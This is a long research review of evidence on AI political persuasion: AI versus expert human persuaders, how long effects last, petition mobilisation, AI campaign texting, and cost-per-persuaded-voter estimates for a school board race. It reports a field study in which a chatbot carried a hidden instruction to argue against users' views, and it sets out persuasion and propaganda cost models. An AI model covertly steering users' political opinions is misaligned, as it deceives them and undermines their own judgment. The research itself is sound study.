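A campaign's alternative to a chatbot is usually a person, so comparing the two matters as much as measuring the chatbot's effect alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, then chatted by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The conversations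 lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong reasons to try hard. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

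| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, nearly twice as far as the canvassers did. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

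To test whether humans could catch up, Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasion rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in the same experiment.

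The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. People hardly noticed which persuaders were making things up.

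This matters for local campaigns because many would reach voters by text message, and few people read 300-word texts from a sender they don't know. At ordinary texting length, an AI would probably no longer outperform a very good human persuader, but it would still match one, and small campaigns rarely have anyone that good.

The comparison also left out some human advantages. The canvassers had to type, though their experience was mostly in talking to people, and the researchers blocked pasting, so nobody could reuse a prepared answer. Every persuader was also a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a neighbour, a coach or a child's former teacher, who do much of the persuading in a school board race.

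### How long the shift lasts

Part of the change in opinion lasts for a month. Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month after the presidential conversations, and 84% responded. About a third of each person's initial change remained, or a quarter if everyone who dropped out is assumed to have returned to their old opinion. Comparing the two groups directly gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues did not follow up on the ballot question. In the British experiments of 2025, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

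The effects had mostly disappeared when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A local campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last weeks before people vote, or just before postal ballots arrive. The effects of mailings and television adverts also faded in the field experiments, so AI has not removed the problem. A campaign that can hold conversations cheaply could repeat them, but nobody has tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

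### Signing petitions and giving money

Changing opinions does little for a campaign unless people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with an AI lead people to act. The 14,779 British participants each spent about seven minutes talking with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as a signatory, a person had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

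The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. It also raised donations to the organisation by about 5% of the bonus money that participants could give away.

The techniques that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act, produced a gain of 23.7 points. The gains in signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while the changes in opinion were concentrated among people who did not.

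Mobilisation may matter more than persuasion in a zoning case. A residents' group that wants fifty letters sent to a planning commission can seek them from neighbours who already agree but haven't written, without trying to persuade opponents. A seven-minute chat that raises signing by 13 to 20 points among willing participants would help greatly, if neighbours agreed to the chat.

AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the expert experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when people had a new £1 to give.

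These acts are all quick and easy, whereas speaking at a hearing takes an evening and voting in an off-cycle election requires knowing that there is one. In Lin and colleagues' presidential test, among people who were not certain to vote, talking with their own candidate's AI raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points more than talking with the rival's AI did. People overstate their intention to vote, so the effect on actual turnout is probably smaller.

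### How people judge automated outreach

In the expert experiments, participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine. A campaign that hides its use of AI risks exposure, but disclosing it has drawbacks too. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them and then imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to contact them. Participants read that the contact would be either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and that the aim was either to inform or to persuade.

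People rated the chatbot as less acceptable than the human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about half a point, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly trying to persuade people had similar effects, but it had a much larger effect than using AI on how much they felt the campaign threatened their freedom to decide.

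Using AI did not change how willing people were to take part. Their average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. This should reassure campaigns only slightly, because the participants were regular survey-takers describing an imagined encounter.

A candidate's chatbot can persuade only the people who talk with it, but everyone who hears that she uses one may think less of her. In a town where news travels fast, a school board candidate could lose more goodwill than she gains, especially if she is running on her ties to the community. Nobody has measured how many votes a candidate loses from half a point of disapproval.

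A campaign's chatbot is also obviously partisan from the start. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in three-round conversations about economic misconceptions, people were harder to persuade when they believed the chatbot was politically biased.

### What carries over to a school board race

The size of these effects depends heavily on the setting. In the British experiments, just reading a 200-word message moved opinion by 6 points or more, whereas campaign contact late in a general election had almost no effect in Kalla and Broockman's review. The results differ partly because attitudes on a policy are easier to shift than a choice of candidate. Much of the rest of the difference is probably because participants in the experiments were paid to read to the end.

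The comparison between AI and human persuaders should hold up better outside the experiments, since both worked under the same artificial conditions. If a conversation with a canvasser would move a school board voter by a few points, a long text conversation with an AI might move the same voter up to twice as far.

Low-profile local questions would probably show larger effects than national ones. The presidential test produced the smallest shifts. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI had less to add because people had long been exposed to information about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They also report that people less involved in politics moved more. The field experiments on ballot measures also suggest that voters are easier to move when they know little about a choice.

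The case has three weak points. First, Question 4, on psychedelics, was the subject of a statewide campaign, so it was not obscure, and its large effects may come from the topic. Second, voters in a race with 12% turnout are probably older and more involved in politics than average, and Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among politically involved people and some evidence of smaller effects among older people. Third, AI persuades by supplying facts, and few are available about an unknown candidate.

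From these tests, a reasonable guess is that a completed conversation would raise support for a school board candidate by 2 to 10 points immediately afterwards. The lower end matches the presidential test and the upper end the Canadian and Polish ones. About a third of that might remain a month later. Rival campaigns would reduce it further, and much of the effect could cancel out if each side had an equally good chatbot and voters talked with both. In the Massachusetts test, people who heard opposite cases ended far apart, but no participant heard both.

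None of these experiments covered a local decision such as a school board race, a school bond or a zoning dispute. The most useful missing test would offer a conversation with an AI to randomly chosen voters in a real local race, count everyone who declined, and check afterwards how people voted. One town has too few voters for this, so researchers would have to combine dozens of districts that vote on the same day.

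## Field trials and campaign deployments: how many voters AI reaches

In the survey experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a persuasive AI. In everyday life, an AI can reach voters in two main ways. A voter may open a chatbot such as ChatGPT for another purpose and get an unrequested political argument, or a campaign may text voters and have a chatbot handle the replies. Researchers have tested the first in a large field experiment. Figures for the second come mostly from campaigns and the companies that sell them the software.

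### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which ran from August to late September 2026. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

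- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do this only once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the talk had already turned to subjects such as jobs, taxes or money.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of basic income.

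Everyone could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
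| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words in sentences about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The second row treats the payment as a ballot question, with supporters voting yes and everyone else voting no. On that measure the covert arguments had no clear effect.

Many people never saw the arguments. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the first group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

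Low reach explains only part of the tenfold gap between the two results. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who saw an argument because of the instruction. Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the effect, leaving it about a fifth as large as the effect of an open conversation.

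The rest of the gap probably exists because passing remarks are not very persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. In a separate test, a single open conversation with either of the two AI models moved attitudes by more than half a standard deviation, so the choice of models does not explain the gap.

Users in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the trial.

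### What this means for a chatbot's owner and for a local campaign

A company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions would therefore gain little and might lose customers. Velez and colleagues point out that the trial could overstate or understate a company's influence. They paid people to use the chatbot often and added features that gave it openings to persuade them, and a more divisive issue would probably have produced smaller effects. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A determined company could also train its model to persuade, or have it argue more forcefully and accept the risk of exposure.

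Local races would give such a company even fewer opportunities. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. A school board race in an odd year presumably comes up far less often.

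A campaign may have more success by influencing the sources a chatbot uses. Velez and colleagues suggest that chatbots drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than those the study measured. A chatbot may find little about a first-time school board candidate beyond the campaign's own website, so the campaign could shape the chatbot's answers to voters without texting anyone.

Otherwise, a local campaign has to contact voters itself, and the conversation is about the election from the first message. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that an AI persuades much more when it stays on the subject, even if it hides its aim. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media's effects on mental health favourably or to give both sides. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard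 deviations, five times the effect of the passing remarks about basic income. The effect was about 0.10 three weeks later and too small to distinguish from zero by nine weeks.

A campaign's chatbot could thus probably persuade some of the people who talk with it, but the experiment doesn't show how many people would talk with it. Its recruitment gives a rough idea of how strangers respond to an unexpected message. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and about 7,100 (0.14%) started the first survey, even though the study paid participants.

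### How campaigns text voters with AI

AI texting services all work much like Convos, one of the best known. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and event details, which Convos uses to set up a chatbot. A short first text goes to a list of voters, and the chatbot answers anyone who replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos encourages campaigns to say in the first text that an AI is behind it, and that the system stops texting people who ask it to.

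In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a person usually writes the first message. The AI then answers within seconds, in many languages, at any hour. Campaigns have also tried AI phone calls, but US regulators restricted them after a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their 2024 primary.

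Nobody knows how many campaigns use these services. Javaid reports that Convos worked with ten in 2025, hoped for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. Many clients prefer not to be named, partly because they are unsure how the public will react.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the US House in a heavily Republican West Virginia district, had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes him as "personally pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters. He hoped the chatbots would help people feel listened to, and he called the decision to use them probably the most complicated of his campaign.

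### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The most detailed public figures come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, and offered a virtual assistant that would answer questions about her record until election day. The committee told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

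The conversations took place in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A full-time canvasser who talks with 40 to 50 people a day would need at least 200 working days to reach that many voters.

Neither outlet gives a price. An online aggregator puts the cost at about $84,000 for 1.17 million texts and 21,316 conversations, but this figure is unconfirmed and too weak to rely on alone. The two counts of texts roughly agree. The counts of conversations differ, but both could be right if one counts people and the other counts separate exchanges, since a voter who texted on two days might count twice. Replies asking the campaign to stop might also be included in only one total.

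If the spending figure is right, each text cost about 7 cents, and each conversation cost $3.94 using the higher count of conversations or about $8.40 using the lower one. A canvasser's conversation costs $6 to $8 in wages, so the AI may have been no cheaper per conversation. Most of the money would have gone to texting the 99% of people who did not answer, and better AI does not lower that cost.

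The election result is weak evidence of whether the texts worked. Taylor won easily, but she and her allies had spent over $5.6 million by late March, compared with about $374,000 for her opponent, Maria Lazar, according to WisPolitics' *Taylor outspends Lazar 15-1 in court race* (2026). Even if the AI texts cost $84,000, they would have been about 1.5% of the spending on Taylor's side.

The people who replied were probably not typical either. Someone who answers a political text from a stranger is likely to be more interested in politics than most, and in the survey experiments, people with less interest in politics changed their views more. Some may have replied only to argue or to test the machine.

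### Reply rates that vendors claim

Companies that sell AI texting quote much higher reply rates than Wisconsin's. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts.

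| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts | People who responded in Wisconsin | 0.9% |
| Unconfirmed aggregator figure | Conversations per text in Wisconsin | 1.8% |
| Vector Political | Conversations per text, 2026 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Vector Political | People who respond, as stated | 5% to 10% |
| Convos' co-founder | Replies per text, as an illustration | 20% |

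Vector's two figures may both be accurate. If each voter got five texts, the company contacted 500,000 people, and its 25,000 conversations would equal 5% of that number. The stated rate could also include people who replied only to say no or to ask the campaign to stop. The rate per text is the safer guide for a campaign buying texts.

The 20% figure comes from *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) by Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos. He wrote that sending 100,000 messages is easy and that the hard part is handling the 20,000 replies. He offered the figure as an example, not a measurement, and it is about 20 times the reply rate his company's software achieved in Wisconsin.

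Missey argues more broadly that AI removes the limit on how many replies a campaign can answer. He is right about large campaigns, which used to ignore most replies or recruit volunteers to answer them. He also says that some people write more when they know they are texting with an AI, though he bases this on experience, not a test. The survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no such gain in willingness to take part.

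Fewer people may see the texts in future. Apple's phones can now filter messages from unknown senders out of the main inbox, and many voters have stopped reading campaign texts. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid she had no idea who was behind them. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, said texting used to work until campaigns overused it. She thought it might still raise turnout but doubted AI should be used to rescue channels that people already hate.

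### Reach in a small district

A 1% reply rate yields thousands of conversations in a state but very few in a town. In a district with 10,000 registered voters, a campaign that finds mobile numbers for 75% of them, the rate in the Ohio study of mostly inactive voters, can text 7,500 people. If 1% reply, it gets 75 conversations, of which perhaps 8 to 15 would run to ten texts or more at the share Vector states.

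One canvasser could talk with 75 people in two days. The candidate could also answer 75 replies herself. At ten minutes each, that would take about 12 hours spread over several weeks, and voters would be talking with the person who wants their vote. In a race this small, AI saves the candidate perhaps a day and a half of work, so the main argument for AI texting, that nobody can answer 20,000 replies by hand, hardly applies.

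AI texting is more useful in a few situations. A candidate with a full-time job may not be able to reply quickly, while a chatbot can answer a question about a school bond at midnight or reply in Vietnamese. The campaign can also text more than once, since voters who ignored the first message may answer the second. But each round costs as much as the first and probably brings fewer replies and more annoyance.

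Low turnout makes the 75 conversations worth less. If the people who replied were no more likely to vote than anyone else, only about 11 of them would vote in a race with 15% turnout. Campaigns can avoid most of this waste by texting only past voters, as they can with mail, but that leaves fewer people to text.

### Local candidates and the case that cheap tools help outsiders

Local campaigns have found several uses for AI besides texting voters. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York after running against his party's establishment, used AI chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers, KSL reports. In Philadelphia, the sheriff's re-election campaign promoted fake news stories written by ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024). In the same article, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that voters who don't know the candidates may be more open to false information.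 Local newspapers that might have corrected it have often closed or cut their coverage.

Several observers expect cheap AI to help candidates with the least money and experience. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* argues that it will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, who can use it as a tool and as a way to attract news coverage. Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden in 2024, relied heavily on AI avatars and won the Democratic contest in American Samoa, where only 91 people voted. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, became the first to use an AI caller that could hold a conversation, which brought her attention that later candidates can't expect.

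Louis DeSipio, who studies elections at the University of California, Irvine, said in the university's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026) that AI could help people considering a school board or city council race, who rarely have professional consultants, decide whether to run and where to spend their time. His colleague Michael Tesler expected better targeting to help mainly with getting people to vote.

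If DeSipio is right, AI's largest local effect could be on who runs, since so many local seats are uncontested. Someone who enters an uncontested race because a chatbot helped with the filing rules, leaflet and budget gives voters a choice they would not otherwise have had. That would change the outcome more often than any text message could, but this is only a prediction.

The price of the tools is less of an obstacle than it was, but it can still matter. The Dallas Express reports that AI spending by Texas campaigns ranges from six-figure investments by outside groups to software subscriptions under $200. Even $200 is more than most board members in small districts spend on a whole campaign. A free chatbot can draft a leaflet, but it cannot send texts or supply a list of phone numbers.

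Better-funded campaigns can buy the same AI tools and still outspend their opponents on everything else. In Wisconsin, the side with 15 times as much money also sent the AI texts, and it could train the chatbot on Taylor's voting record as a state legislator. A chatbot's mistakes could also badly hurt a local candidate. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a texting company that serves progressive groups, told Javaid that people can get chatbots to say horrific things. In a town of a few thousand, a screenshot of one such reply could reach most of the people who vote.

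### What a randomised test would have to measure

Defend Our Courts counted replies, which don't show how many votes changed. Texting a random half of the list and comparing the two halves would hardly measure persuasion either, because so few people reply. If 1% of people replied and the conversation won over one in ten of them, support would rise by 0.1 percentage points among everyone texted. Detecting an effect that small takes about 3.9 million people in each group, several times the number Defend Our Courts texted.

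A better design would randomize only the people who reply to the campaign's text. The campaign would connect half of them to the AI and send the other half a link to the candidate's website, so both groups would be people willing to answer a text. With 10,000 replies, researchers could detect an effect of about 2.8 points if everyone answered a follow-up survey, or 5.6 points if a quarter did. They could also measure turnout from public records.

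## Estimates of the cost per persuaded voter, with a school board race worked through

Nobody has yet run such a test, so researchers calculate the cost of AI persuasion by combining the price of contacting people with a reply rate and a persuasion effect measured elsewhere. The estimates depend heavily on which costs are included, and the earliest model included only the cost of writing.

### When an LLM saves money on writing

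*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) examines when a propagandist would save money by having an LLM draft social media posts. It takes the cost of human writers from news reports about Russian operations such as the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that paid people to post propaganda. These writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about $0.44 a post.

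With an LLM, a person still has to read each draft and reject the bad ones. The model therefore has five quantities:

- *w*, the hourly wage
- *L*, the number of posts a person writes in an hour
- *α*, how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write one (Musser used 2 to 10)
- *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit
- *IC*, the price of running the LLM for one draft ($0.0006 to $0.024)

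A post written by hand costs *w/L*. Reviewing one draft costs *w/(αL)* in wages plus *IC*, and one usable post takes 1/*p* drafts. The LLM saves money when

(*w/(αL)* + *IC*) / *p* < *w/L*

Because *IC* is so small, this is roughly the same as *α* × *p* > 1. Suppose reviewing is five times faster than writing. Each draft then costs about 9 cents in wages and 1 cent for the LLM. If three drafts in four are usable, a post costs 13 cents, compared with 44 cents for one written by a person. If only one in four is usable, a post costs 40 cents and the saving almost disappears.

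Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges. On average, the LLM broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it cut the cost of writing by about two-thirds, or more than $3 million over ten million posts. In a plain-language summary for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he adds that the LLM was cheaper in almost all cases once half its drafts were usable. The range for *α* was the least certain input, since it came mostly from studies of programmers using tools that suggest code. A current LLM rarely needs four attempts to write an acceptable post, so the 25% threshold is now mainly of historical interest.

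A local campaign saves far less because it writes far fewer posts. At 15 posts an hour and $20 an hour in wages, 200 posts cost $267 to write, so a two-thirds saving is about $180.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by closing their accounts. He assumed each closure would mean half an hour to two hours of extra work for the propagandist. To cancel all the savings from using the company's model, the company would have to catch about one draft in ten. If a freely available model worked 90% as well, the propagandist would switch to it once the company caught about one draft in 500. At that rate, a local campaign generating 300 drafts would probably lose its account once or not at all.

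The model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and distributing the posts, which Musser says can exceed the cost of writing them.

### From the price of a conversation to the price of a vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of getting people's attention in their estimates. They first measured persuasion in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total.

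The first, in December 2024, concerned whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy and presented itself as either a human or an AI. Compared with watching an unrelated video, chatting with the AI raised support by 15.5 percentage points and watching the teacher raised it by 15.7. Five weeks later the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference.

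The second experiment, in March 2025, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On average across three issues, they were equally persuasive. Claude did better at arguing against a higher minimum wage, and the adverts did better at arguing that transgender people should be able to use the restroom matching their gender.

Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of getting people to talk with the chatbot. They advertised it on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first without paying participants and then offering them $1. They also priced a conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Each conversation cost about 5 cents in LLM charges. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so it would take 20 conversations to persuade one person.

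| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation, with LLM charges | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, unpaid | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert, $1 offered | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated the cost of a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip:

1. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view.
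2. The advert's lasting effect in the survey experiment was about 5 points. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of it would survive in real life, which leaves 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000.
3. Two thousand views at 5 cents each cost $100.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the study with nearly the same figures, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for adverts.

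### Why the comparison with adverts is unreliable

The result depends on the assumption that 1% of an advert's survey effect would remain in a real campaign. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate for adverts but left the chatbot's effect at 100% of its survey value.

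If the median share of the survey effect survives (14%), the advert would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a seventh of the cheapest chatbot estimate. At the same advertising price, the advert would cost as much as that estimate if only 2% of the survey effect survived. The advertising price matters just as much. Google's own data put these adverts at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would bring the cost to $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of the survey effect survived.

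Some of the fading may also be counted twice in the 1%. The experts estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied their discount to an effect that had already had five weeks to fade.

There are good reasons to doubt the $7 figure too. Kalla and Broockman's review found almost no effect from campaign contact late in general elections, and people who work in politics tend to overestimate how well messages persuade. Adverts probably work better in a low-profile local race than in a presidential one, but nobody has measured how much of the effect found in surveys carries over to local races.

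The estimate of the chatbot's effect should also be reduced, though probably by less. Its price already includes the cost of advertising to people who never responded, and people who type a reply are paying at least some attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than the survey-takers on Prolific. In the paid Meta test, 59% of people wrote nothing to the chatbot. Counting only the 73 who wrote at least twice raises the cost from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter. If the effect were half as large as in the survey, the three estimates in the table would double to between $96 and $147.

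The 5-point effect is another approximation. It is close to the average of the three immigration questions in the survey, but the effect on the tuition question was 7 points after five weeks. Using 7 would lower the chatbot and advert costs by the same proportion, so it would not change which is cheaper.

The evidence therefore suggests that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs tens of dollars, perhaps over a hundred, and that almost all of that money goes to finding someone willing to talk. It doesn't establish that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than adverts do.

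### Whether newer models lower the price

Three members of the team, Chen, Kalla and Le, later revisited the comparison with newer LLMs in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They ran two more survey experiments with 19,145 participants and concluded that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign adverts. The table compares the first of these experiments, which used four models, with the team's earlier one. Effects are in percentage points.

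| Position argued | Chatbot, March 2025 | Advert, March 2025 | Chatbots, August 2025 | Advert, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The chatbots' effects barely changed, and the chatbots came out ahead mostly because the adverts did worse. A technical fault blanked out the minimum wage advert, so Chen, Kalla and Le got the 5.9 by reweighting the earlier result of 9.7 to match their new participants. On these figures, newer models do not lower the $48 to $74 estimates, though adverts look somewhat more expensive by comparison.

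The choice of model makes a larger difference. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by an average of 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. Telling the chatbot to rely on information, one of the best techniques in the British experiments, raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A small campaign can't assume the instruction will help with whichever model its texting company uses.

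It is also unclear which side of a ballot question can persuade voters more easily. All the models moved people more when arguing for the two policies than against them. But in the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations against the payment and opponents only 0.22 towards it.

The 21-point shift in that experiment is a high estimate of what a current model can do, because the researchers measured it minutes after the conversation. The 5 points that Chen and colleagues used is a cautious estimate of the shift that lasts a month. A campaign that talks to voters just before they fill in their ballots might get a shift between the two.

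### A general formula

One formula covers all these estimates:

cost per persuaded voter = *F*/(*N·r·e*) + *c*/(*r·e*)

A campaign that contacts *N* voters spends *F* + *cN*, where *F* is the fixed cost and *c* is the cost of each contact. If a share *r* of those voters (the reach) take part in a conversation, and a share *e* of those reached (the persuasion effect) change their minds, the campaign persuades *N·r·e* voters. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore (*F* + *cN*) / (*N·r·e*). This formula applies only to elections, not to decisions by boards.

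The second term does not depend on *N*, so it is the same in a village and in a large state. The first term shrinks as *N* grows. An LLM charge of *m* per conversation would add *m/e*. At 5 cents and a 5-point effect, that is $1 per persuaded voter, so LLM charges hardly matter. A low *c* does not guarantee a low cost per persuaded voter, because that cost grows without limit as *e* approaches zero. The automated calls in the 2006 Texas primary cost 5 cents each, but J-PAL reports no measurable effect on the vote.

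### A school board race with 2,000 voters

Suppose a district has 20,000 registered voters and 10% turnout, so 2,000 people vote. One candidate leads by 1,050 votes to 950. To reverse the result by persuasion alone, 51 of the leader's voters have to switch.

The trailing candidate uses an AI texting service to contact the 2,000 people most likely to vote. The Wisconsin Supreme Court campaign gives rough values of *c* = $0.072 per person contacted and *r* = 1.8% of them starting a conversation, though these rest on an unconfirmed spending figure. The texts cost $144 and start 36 conversations. If the conversations have a 5-point effect, 1.8 people switch, at a cost of $80 each.

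That $80 per vote is close to the $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated for unpaid recruitment through Meta. At that price, 51 votes would cost only $4,080, but the campaign can't get that many because it runs out of voters after texting all 2,000 people.

If the campaign also spends $5,000 on a consultant, software set-up and a voter file, this fixed cost adds $2,778 per persuaded voter. Spread over a million voters, the same $5,000 adds less than $6 per persuaded voter.

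The table repeats the calculation with the 21-point effect and with half the reply rate. The halved rate matches the 0.9% that the campaign's sponsor gave Wisconsin Public Radio.

| Reach | Effect, points | Conversations | People who switch | Texting cost per switch | Added by a $5,000 fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 5 | 36 | 1.8 | $80 | $2,778 |
| 1.8% | 21 | 36 | 7.6 | $19 | $661 |
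| 0.9% | 5 | 18 | 0.9 | $160 | $5,556 |
| 0.9% | 21 | 18 | 3.8 | $38 | $1,323 |

Even the best case falls far short of 51. The 21-point rows are also overestimates, because everyone in that experiment talked with an AI that argued against their existing view. In a real race, some of the people who reply already support the candidate. If half of them do, the 7.6 becomes 3.8.

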